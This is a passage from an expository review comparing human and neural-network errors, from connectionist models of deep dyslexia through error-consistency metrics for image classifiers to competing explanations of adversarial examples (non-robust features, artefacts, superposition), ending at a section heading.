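The damaged network made visual, semantic and mixed errors together, as the patients did. Even damage to the processing of meaning could make it confuse words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot". This happens because the two words share most of their letters, so they activate mostly the same connections, and the network's first estimates of their meanings tend to be close together. Feedback among the units then has to move these estimates towards two very different attractors.

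In an invented example, meanings lie on a line, with "dog" at 1, "cat" at 3 and "cot" at 9, and the network settles on the meaning nearest its first guess. The basin of "cat" therefore runs from 2 to 6. The spelling of "cat" leads to a first guess of 4, because the letters it shares with "cot" pull the guess towards that meaning.

| Damage | First guess for "cat" | Basin of "cat" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
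| None | 4 | 2 to 6 | "cat" |
| Between spelling and meaning | 1.5 | 2 to 6 | "dog" (semantic) |
| Between spelling and meaning | 6.5 | 2 to 6 | "cot" (visual) |
| In the feedback that forms attractors | 4 | 4.5 to 6 | "dog" (semantic) |
| In the feedback that forms attractors | 4 | 2 to 3.5 | "cot" (visual) |

Damage before the meaning stage shifts the network's initial estimate of a word's meaning, and damage to the feedback shifts the edges of the basins. Either can make a word end up in a neighbouring basin, which may belong to a word with a similar meaning or a similar spelling. Both kinds of error should therefore appear wherever the damage occurs, though its location can change their proportions. "Rat" resembles "cat" in both ways, so it is more likely to be a neighbour, which would explain why mixed errors are especially common.

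Attractors also help explain why these errors look human. Even after damage, the feedback tends to turn a faulty pattern into the meaning of a real word, similar to the clean-up that Rumelhart and McClelland wanted for "membled". Whether an error looks human or bizarre may therefore depend on a late stage of processing rather than on how badly the earlier stages went wrong.

To test whether the result depended on one network's design, Plaut and Shallice varied the connections and the training method, and extended the model to produce spoken words. They traced the symptoms to four properties. Three are general features of such networks: spelling and meaning stored as patterns across many units, learning by small adjustments that reduce error, and attractors for word meanings. The fourth is an added assumption that concrete words have richer meanings than abstract ones, which helps explain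 why patients read "table" more easily than "justice". Their work established that a network's architecture can produce a pattern of errors without a separate fault for each kind.

It did not establish that deep dyslexia arises this way in the brain. Three patients made semantic errors but few if any visual ones, whereas the account predicts a mixture. Their difficulty may have been in producing spoken words, after the meaning stage. Some researchers proposed instead that deep dyslexic patients read with the right half of the brain, although at least one patient with many of the symptoms lost the ability to read after a second stroke on the left. Shallice himself had argued in 1988 that error patterns were not a suitable basis for conclusions about normal reading.

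Support for attractors in normal reading came later from people without brain damage. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) compared a recurrent reading network with people trying to read degraded words. The people's errors followed a paradoxical pattern, which the network reproduced because of the attractors it had formed during learning. McLeod and colleagues concluded only that normal reading "may involve" attractors.

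## Comparing human and machine mistakes image by image

Plaut and Shallice compared the kinds of errors made by damaged networks and dyslexic patients, so a network could match the patients without misreading the same words as any of them. With image classifiers, researchers can apply a stricter test by showing people and networks the same pictures and checking whether they get the same ones wrong.

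### Error consistency

Suppose a person gets 90% of a set of pictures right and a network gets 80%. Even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, the two will often agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p1 and p2 and their errors are independent, both are right with probability p1p2 and both are wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

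c_exp = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Geirhos and colleagues measure error consistency with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that compares the observed agreement, c_obs, with this figure:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A kappa of 1 means that the two always fail on the same pictures. At 0 their failures overlap no more than chance predicts, and below 0 they tend to fail on different pictures. If the person and the network agree on 80% of the pictures, kappa is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. For a set of 100 pictures, the numbers look like this:

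| Result | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
| Only the person right | 18 | 15 |
| Only the network right | 8 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |

The whole effect comes from three extra pictures that both got wrong. With the same accuracies, one more shared error would raise kappa to 0.31, and one fewer would lower it to 0.15.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of pictures on which one system would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, while answering independently on the rest. When the accuracies differ, the share depends on which one copies. In the example, it is a third if the network copies the person and less than a fifth if the person copies the network.

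Different accuracies also limit how high kappa can go. The network in the example fails on 20 pictures and the person on 10, so they must disagree on at least 10. In general, c_obs cannot exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|, which caps kappa at 0.62 here. If only one system makes errors, kappa is 0 no matter how many it makes. If neither does, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Which wrong label they choose

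Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes bears for books. Kappa could be high for this pair, but few people would say they make the same mistakes.

Their alternative, misclassification agreement, uses only the pictures that both systems got wrong. Let o be the share of these pictures on which the two chose the same wrong label. Let q1(i) and q2(i) be the shares to which each system gave label i. If they chose independently, the share of matching labels would be

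e = q1(1)q2(1) + q1(2)q2(2) + … + q1(n)q2(n),

and misclassification agreement is (o − e)/(1 − e), the same correction for chance as before.

Suppose two systems both misclassify the same 20 images and give the same wrong label on 12 of them, so that o is 0.6. If both spread their wrong answers evenly over ten labels, e is 0.1 and misclassification agreement is 0.56. If both only ever answer "cat" or "dog", half the time each, e is 0.5 and misclassification agreement falls to 0.2. The second score is lower because two systems that call every unclear picture a cat or a dog will often give the same wrong label by chance.

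The two measures often give different results. Xu and colleagues plotted both for every pair of people and networks on 14 sets of distorted pictures. Pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily distorted pictures, where two systems can fail on the same pictures but give different wrong answers. The opposite combination occurred mostly at high accuracy, where misclassification agreement is unreliable because it is based on very few shared errors. Two people who each get 90% of 160 pictures right would share only 1.6 errors by chance.

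### Networks that resembled each other more than people

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency for this purpose in a 2020 study that compared 16 convolutional networks with people. The pictures included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and "cue-conflict" images, which combine one object's shape with another's surface texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels into these categories.

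For the 1,280 cue-conflict images, they scored an answer as right if it matched the shape:

| Pair | Kappa on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections, and its designers modelled it on the primate visual system. Its errors were still much closer to those of ResNet-50, a standard network without feedback, than to those of people. Networks also agreed with one another more than people did on line drawings and silhouettes. The highest kappa in the study, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

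Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. That seems right, but the low kappas are weaker evidence for it than they look. People averaged 77.5% on the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 scored 18%. Kappa cannot exceed about 0.12 when accuracies are that far apart, whichever pictures the network fails on. For the line drawings, where people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, the limit is about 0.05. A kappa near zero was therefore almost guaranteed. The accuracy gap is better evidence, since the networks failed on most of the drawings that people recognised easily.

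Silhouettes gave a fairer comparison, with people averaging 75% accuracy and networks 54%. On these images, networks that did better on ImageNet also made errors more like people's. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks were slightly less consistent with people, but people and networks were both about 96% accurate, so there were few errors to compare.

### Children and adults fail on the same pictures

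People's shared errors might simply reflect how much they have seen over their lives. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this by comparing 146 children aged 4 to 15 with nine adults and five networks. The children played a role-playing game and answered by pointing at icons. In one experiment, the researchers turned 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels black or white and told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures.

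On the undistorted pictures, the networks' errors overlapped with people's no more than they would by chance. On the noisy ones, kappa averaged 0.127 between networks and people, and 0.361 between people of different age groups. Even children aged four to six tended to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults.

It is hard to attribute this to the quantity of images. The largest network in the study matched the accuracy of 13- to 15-year-olds on distorted pictures after training on about 7.2 billion images. The teenagers had seen about 779 million, by a generous estimate that counts every eye movement as a new image. The quality of the images could still explain it, since children see objects from many angles and can also touch them.

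The averages are rough because each experiment had only three adults, and because children could stop after any block of 20 pictures, so Huber and colleagues accepted pairs with as few as 20 pictures in common. The older networks were also far less accurate than people on noisy pictures, which again limits kappa. Agreement between networks was low too, with a highest average kappa of 0.18, compared with very high values in the 2020 study. This is possibly because these five networks differed much more than those in the 2020 study in accuracy and in training data, which ranged from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images.

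### Texture and shape

The most popular explanation for the difference is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture. Cue-conflict images provide a measure of this:

shape bias = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture).

Huber and colleagues found a shape bias of 0.88 in children aged four to six, and up to about 0.97 in the other age groups. None of the networks they tested, including those trained on the most data, reached the human level.

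If texture explains the networks' unusual errors, networks that rely more on shape should make more human-like ones. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained with different amounts of "stylized" data, which are photographs repainted in the style of a random painting so that texture no longer identifies the object. As shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%, kappa with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.066 to 0.195. This fits the explanation, but the test is partly circular. Shape answers count as correct, so a network that relies more on shape is also more accurate, which raises the maximum kappa it can reach.

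In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers with a ResNet, a convolutional network, after training both on the same two sets of photographs. The transformers had a higher shape bias and a higher kappa with people, as the explanation predicts. But the ResNet was closer to people when the researchers counted how often each system mistook each of the 16 categories for each of the others, which gives 240 possible confusions.

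They also trained both kinds of network further on rotated, blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered photographs. Shape bias rose in both, but the ResNet's kappa with people fell and the transformer's did not reliably change. Relying more on shape is evidently not enough to produce human-like errors. One reason may be that shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the image's shape or texture. Calling the elephant-skinned cat a bottle is probably stranger than calling it a cat or an elephant, but it has no effect on a network's shape bias.

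### What more training data changed

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, repainted photographs and pictures with various kinds of noise and blur. The people made 85,120 judgments in a darkened laboratory. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second before a noise pattern cut their processing short.

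The largest gains in accuracy came from more training images rather than new designs. The networks' errors changed less, and they still tended to fail on different images from people. Most networks made errors similar to one another's, even when some had learned from labelled images and others from unlabelled ones. In many of the image sets, however, networks trained on ten to a thousand times as many images made errors more consistent with people's.

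Changing the training method alone had little effect. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, produced networks that handled some kinds of noise unusually well. But Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images were altered in the same ways, so the altered images had made the difference. Adversarial training, in which a network practises on images changed slightly to fool it, increased shape bias but made the networks more sensitive to random distortions. In some cases, rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by at least half (the reported "50% drop" could be relative or in percentage points).

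The network most consistent with people was a vision-transformer version of CLIP. The comparison cannot show whether this was due to CLIP's training on captions or to the number of images it was trained on. CLIP was trained on far more images than a standard ImageNet network, and more images had also made networks trained without captions more consistent with people.

### How much a kappa can vary by chance

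Klein and colleagues reanalyzed these data because earlier work had often reported kappa without a margin of error. They used bootstrapping, which draws pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They did this thousands of times, recalculated kappa on each new set, and took the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval.

The intervals were wide. In simulations with 400 pictures, they spanned at least 0.2, roughly the whole difference between people and networks in the 2021 study. Each test condition in that study had between 160 and 640 pictures. When accuracy is close to 100%, small samples also make kappa too low on average, because in some of them one system makes no errors, which gives a kappa of zero.

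Averaging over many conditions and people reduces the noise, and people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with any network. The ranking of the networks was less certain. Each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, though the reshuffled rankings still put about 94% of pairs in the original order. Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain. On error consistency, they could establish only that CLIP came first, and any of the top ten might have been second. They did not have the individual answers behind the Brain-Score results, so they simulated them.

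For future tests, they recommend at least 1,000 pictures per system and accuracies of about 75%, never above 90%. More pictures would not remove the bias from unequal accuracies. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their kappa can be higher than that of a person and a much weaker or stronger network. Dropping the conditions with large accuracy gaps would not easily fix this, because each network would then be tested on a different set of conditions.

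### A scale of difficulty set by people

Averaging over conditions also mixes pictures that people find easy with pictures nobody can recognise. The distortion settings cannot separate them, because nobody can say how much blur equals a given loss of contrast. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore ranked distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They used 14 types of distortion from the 2021 data, covering 65 conditions with four people in each.

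They first converted each accuracy a into ln(a/(1 − a)), its logit, which spreads out values close to 100%. The difficulty score for a condition is then

Δ = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / (standard deviation on undistorted pictures).

On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 80% therefore scores about −2.7, and one that lowers it to 50% scores about −7.6.

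A clustering method sorted the scores into four regimes. The "reference" regime contains undistorted and barely distorted pictures. In the "near" regime people make moderately more errors, and in the "far" regime they struggle badly. In the "extreme" regime they do no better than guessing among the 16 categories, so Xu and colleagues left those pictures out when they compared networks with people.

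People's errors changed as the pictures became harder to recognise. In the near regime, people tended to fail on the same pictures and fairly often gave the same wrong label, as if the distortion had led them to a particular false answer. In the far regime, shared wrong labels declined faster than shared failures. This was clearest at low contrast, where people agreed strongly on which pictures they could not recognise but hardly at all on what to call them.

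Xu and colleagues then tested 31 networks: 13 convolutional networks, nine that they classed as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models. For each network, they averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided that average by the same average for pairs of people. A score of 1 would mean that a network's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

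In the near regime, vision-language models and convolutional networks ranked above vision transformers, but in the far regime convolutional networks ranked below both other types. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract matches the results.) Only the vision-language models did well in both regimes, and no network came close to the overall agreement between people. Several networks did come close on misclassification agreement alone in the near regime, so mild distortions seem to mislead people and networks in some of the same ways.

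Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks do well under mild distortion because texture and shape are both still partly visible and usually point to the same object. Under these conditions, a network can make human-like errors while using a different cue from the one people use. Severe distortion destroys fine texture, and transformers may cope better with the coarse information that remains. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by manipulating the cues.

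Differences in accuracy may instead explain some of the reversal. Under severe blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. If people get half the pictures right and a network is only guessing, kappa cannot exceed 0.125. Dividing by the agreement between people does not correct for this, because people are about equally accurate. The low scores may therefore mainly show that these networks could no longer recognise much, and be weaker evidence about whether their errors follow an unusual pattern.

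The vision-language models' lead is just as hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues propose that knowledge from captions may guide these models towards human-like confusions. But the CLIP models also trained on much larger collections of images, while most of the other networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million, so the amount of data could also explain the lead. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which date from 2021 and 2022, so the gap between people and 2026 models could be quite different.

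### Similar mistakes and similar internal representations

In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested whether networks that make similar mistakes also process images similarly. They compared measures of error similarity with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks represent the same pictures internally. Within a given set of pictures, networks with more similar errors generally had more similar internal representations. These correlations were strong, but they weakened when the researchers pooled different sets.

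The choice of wrong label sometimes revealed a difference that error consistency did not. On a collection of difficult natural photographs, the convolutional network Inception had noticeably different internal representations from the other convolutional networks and chose different wrong labels, but error consistency barely distinguished it from them.

These results are good evidence that we can learn something about a network's internal processing from its errors. They are weaker evidence about people, because the study had no internal measurements of them. Many of the networks had related designs and the same training data, so similar errors and similar representations could easily occur together. A person and a network have much less in common, so the same correlation may not hold between them.

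## What networks respond to in images that fool them

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered or built so that a network misclassifies it. People may see nothing wrong with the image, whereas blur and noise make pictures harder to recognise for people as well as for networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2014. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a famous case in which a network recognised a panda in a photograph but labelled a nearly identical copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

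A fooling image, such as the coloured static that Nguyen and colleagues produced, contains no object that people can recognise, but a network still labels it confidently. People can often guess the label (see the next section), but their guesses do not explain what the network responded to.

The usual way to alter a photograph is to turn training around, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels instead. A program works out how each pixel value affects the score of a chosen wrong label, moves all the values slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If the total change grows too large, the program shrinks it back to a limit ε. For changes δ_1 to δ_n, the limit is often

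√(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_n²) ≤ ε.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that size spread evenly over the picture would alter each number by less than 0.01.

An early explanation was overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its particular training pictures. If the gibbon photographs happened to share some meaningless speckle, the network might treat speckle as a sign of gibbons. But adversarial examples often transfer, which means they also fool networks with different designs and independently chosen training images. Buckner notes that these networks often even give the same wrong label. Random accidents can hardly explain this, because a network trained on other photographs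 would learn other accidents, although the networks could still share a systematic fault.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the networks share something useful: they respond to real patterns in photographs that people do not notice. To make this precise, they considered a task with two labels, written y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the whole dataset. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some positive ρ

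average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make to each image. For some positive γ,

average of [smallest value of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature in their sense passes the first test but fails the second, even with γ set to 0. Suppose the label y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature for ear shape might have an average y·f(x) of 0.6. A small change to the pixels can lower that by only 0.1, leaving 0.5, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern in the fur might average 0.4, but if a small change can lower that by 1, the worst case is −0.6 and the pattern points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ear feature for being robust.

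### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in real photographs by training a network on CIFAR-10 and using it to build a new training set. They altered each photograph slightly until the network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the photographs looked normal but had the wrong labels. They trained a second network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

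When the new classes were picked at random, the second network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class took the label of the next one in the list, so every dog became a "frog". The network could have learned to call anything that looks like a dog a "frog", which would have worked on the training set but failed on nearly every test photograph. It still got 43.7% of the test photographs right.

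Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often the answers followed the shifted labels, and repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained first network, one that had practised on altered images. (A later section compares such networks with people.)

| First network | Second network's answers that were correct | Answers that followed the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
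| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The tiny changes evidently influenced the second network more than the visible animals did when the first network was an ordinary one, but the second network mostly learned the visible rule when the first was adversarially trained. This contrast is good evidence that the changes made with the ordinary network contained information about the classes. That information was far from complete, since 43.7% is well below 95.3%.

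### Training images without the brittle patterns

The other experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each photograph, such as one of a dog, Ilyas and colleagues picked another at random, such as one of a truck. They altered the truck photograph until an adversarially trained network's last set of features had nearly the same values as for the dog, and labelled the result "dog". Because the starting photograph was chosen at random, anything left over from the truck could not help to predict "dog". They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they also rebuilt the photographs using the features of an ordinary network.

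| How the network learned | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

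The network in the third row resisted nearly half of the weaker attacks without being trained on any adversarial examples. Changing only the training images made it more robust, so the vulnerability cannot come entirely from the network's design or the training method.

This network was also about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Most of that drop may come from rebuilding the images rather than from losing useful but non-robust features, because the network in the last row lost nearly eight points without becoming any more robust. The smaller loss from adversarial training, about four and a half points, is probably a better guide to how much non-robust features contribute to accuracy.

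Non-robust features would also explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### What might have leaked from the first network

Eric Wallace, one of several researchers who published comments on these experiments, objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, so its alterations could have passed that knowledge to the second network. The second network would then have learned from the first rather than from the photographs, a process called distillation.

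Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the effect also occurs between different network designs, so the second network cannot simply be reconstructing the first one's weights. The second network may well be copying the first one's features, but this would help on ordinary photographs only if those features predicted the right labels there. They compared this to a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that label could learn the same association and label some real frogs correctly.

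Gabriel Goh pointed out a different leak, through features that people can see. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, but the attack moves it slightly towards each new label, which creates a weak but real correlation. This correlation could account for part of the 63.3%. The shifted-label set avoids the problem because a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse a feature whose value of 1 points to the wrong answer, so the 43.7% is the safer result.

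Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. New networks trained on these examples could not learn to classify ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the non-transferring examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. So overfitting may still explain some adversarial examples, though not those that transfer.

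The reply to Wallace convincingly shows that the features are useful, but not where they come from. A pattern might predict labels because it is in the photographs, or because networks of this kind create it whenever they process such photographs.

### Real patterns and artefacts

Buckner, a philosopher, argues that the debate was limited to whether the patterns were signal or noise. Some may instead be artefacts, which are systematic patterns created when an instrument or network interacts with its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, provides information about where the light source was, but its shape and colour depend on the lens as much as on the scene.

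The Doppler effect is another example. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch because the train is moving relative to the listener, even though the horn itself has not changed. A listener who doesn't know this will wrongly conclude that the horn changed. Knowing the cause also makes it possible to work out the train's speed from the drop in pitch.

The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what happens in a network, because it arises when someone builds a complicated signal out of simple parts. A signal that jumps from −1 to 1 can be approximated by adding up sine waves:

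(4/π) × (sin x + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …).

With five waves, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 just after the jump, then settles near 1. With 125 waves, the overshoot is much closer to the jump but still reaches about 1.18, and no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about the signal's height. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats but mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

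A network that relies on an artefact may label ordinary photographs correctly again and again, because the artefact occurs with the label in those photographs. Its answer fails when an attacker produces the pattern without its usual cause, or when somebody mistakes the pattern for a property of the object.

A pattern that people cannot see is also not necessarily an artefact. Buckner gives the example of birds with four types of colour receptor, which can see contrasts that exist in plumage but are invisible to most people.

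### The problem of "grue"

Testing a network on more ordinary photographs would not settle which patterns it ought to use. Buckner connects this difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours after t.

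We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since "green" can be defined that way too. If "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, then "green" means grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practice. W. V. Quine suggested a better reason, which is that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive.

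A network has no such history. In ordinary photographs, the ears and the faint pattern in the fur both occur with the label "dog", so success supports relying on either. An adversarial example separates the two, like the first emerald after t, and the network follows the pattern that people would ignore. People have good practical reasons to call the answer wrong, but the training data did not contain those reasons. Quine also expected mature sciences to give up intuitive similarity where other features worked better, so a pattern that people find unnatural could still be worth using.

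### More features than dimensions

A different kind of explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer that produces two numbers has two dimensions, so its state can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature corresponds to a direction on the sheet. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

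If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, each of length 1, the network can read off feature j by measuring how far its state extends in direction v_j:

readout of j = a_j + sum over the other features i of a_i × (v_i · v_j).

The product v_i · v_j measures the overlap and is 0 for directions at right angles. Everything after a_j is interference.

In an invented example, a layer stores "stripes" in the direction (1, 0), "wheels" in (0, 1) and "feathers" in (0.6, 0.8). Feathers overlap with stripes by 0.6 and with wheels by 0.8. The next layer ignores any readout below 0.9 to filter out this interference.

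| What the image contains | State of the layer | Readouts: stripes, wheels, feathers | What passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | Stripes |
| Wheels | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | Wheels |
| Feathers | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | Feathers |
| Wheels and a trace of stripes (0.2) | (0.2, 1) | 0.2, 1, 0.92 | Wheels and feathers |

The arrangement works perfectly as long as the features appear one at a time. In the last row, a trace of stripes too weak to register alone makes the network detect feathers on a car. With more features, the individual changes can be even smaller. If 400 features each overlap with a target by 0.05, raising each by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the target's readout, as much as if the target were fully present. The change would look like noise to a person because those 400 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

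### Experiments on superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When most features were absent from most inputs, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, they stored five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. As superposition formed, the small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack, according to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

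Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with small networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. They increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability generally rose with it. But vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

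Nobody can yet directly count the features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, a convolutional network, indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoder rebuilt activity more accurately for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features in the last layer as unaltered images did.

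This part of the evidence is weaker. Shi and colleagues note that something other than superposition might affect the autoencoder's errors. They also cite Leonard Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently and found that the number can rise as networks become harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and see how that affected its vulnerability.

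Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, got closer to such a test. They first gave small networks the artificial task of identifying which of several groups of numbers had the largest total, which let them recalculate the right answer after every attack. When the networks had fewer dimensions than classes, the attacks closely matched the changes predicted from the overlaps between classes, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

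When the inputs to these networks were unrelated to one another, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. That figure rose to 98% when the inputs were related in a way that forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. Adversarial examples may therefore also transfer between two networks because similar data led both to pack their features in similar ways.

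Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the final scores. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted such side effects well, with an average correlation of 0.89. Someone who knows the overlaps can therefore predict part of what happens, so these errors are not fully uninterpretable, even though they look arbitrary.

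With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but Shi and colleagues report that the networks' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant across the different widths. This is the most important limit on the evidence for superposition. Superposition can cause adversarial examples, but removing most of it from the final layer did not prevent them. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which Stevinson and colleagues did not measure in the same way.

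### How the explanations could be separated

Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer features to store, they needed less superposition.

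However, this neat result is largely due to the experiment's design. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attacks depended on the size of the whole input. In the setting with the rarest features, an attack could change the input by roughly 0.9, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. An attack could easily outweigh any weak feature, so dropping them all was probably the best the networks could do.

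The accounts do make different predictions about some experiments:

| Experiment | If the patterns are in the photographs | If they are artefacts | If superposition is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the patterns without a deep network | They are still there | They are absent | No particular pattern is necessary |
| Process the same photographs in a very different way | The same patterns work | The patterns change or disappear | The attacks change if the overlaps do |
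| Give the layers more dimensions | Little changes | It depends on how the artefact arises | Fewer attacks succeed |

Goh examined linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values, and found some that were useful but not robust. A weighted sum has no layers in which an artefact could form, so at least some of the brittle patterns seem to be in the photographs themselves.

The second experiment resembles what Buckner calls triangulation. A pattern that appears under many different methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Transfer between network designs is some evidence that a pattern is not an artefact, but designs that share a training method or similar layers could also share an artefact. It would help to know how a suspected artefact arises. For example, researchers traced the faint checkerboard patterns in some generated images to the step size in one operation,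 and could then reduce them. Most of the patterns in adversarial examples do not yet have a comparable explanation.

Another useful test would repeat the shifted-label experiment with two networks that have learned from the same photographs but store their features in different arrangements. Researchers would use the first network to alter the images, then train a new network with the second arrangement on them. The new network should still do well on ordinary images if the alterations contain patterns from the photographs, but it should learn very little if they only exploit overlaps inside the first network.

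## Whether people can predict a network's mistakes

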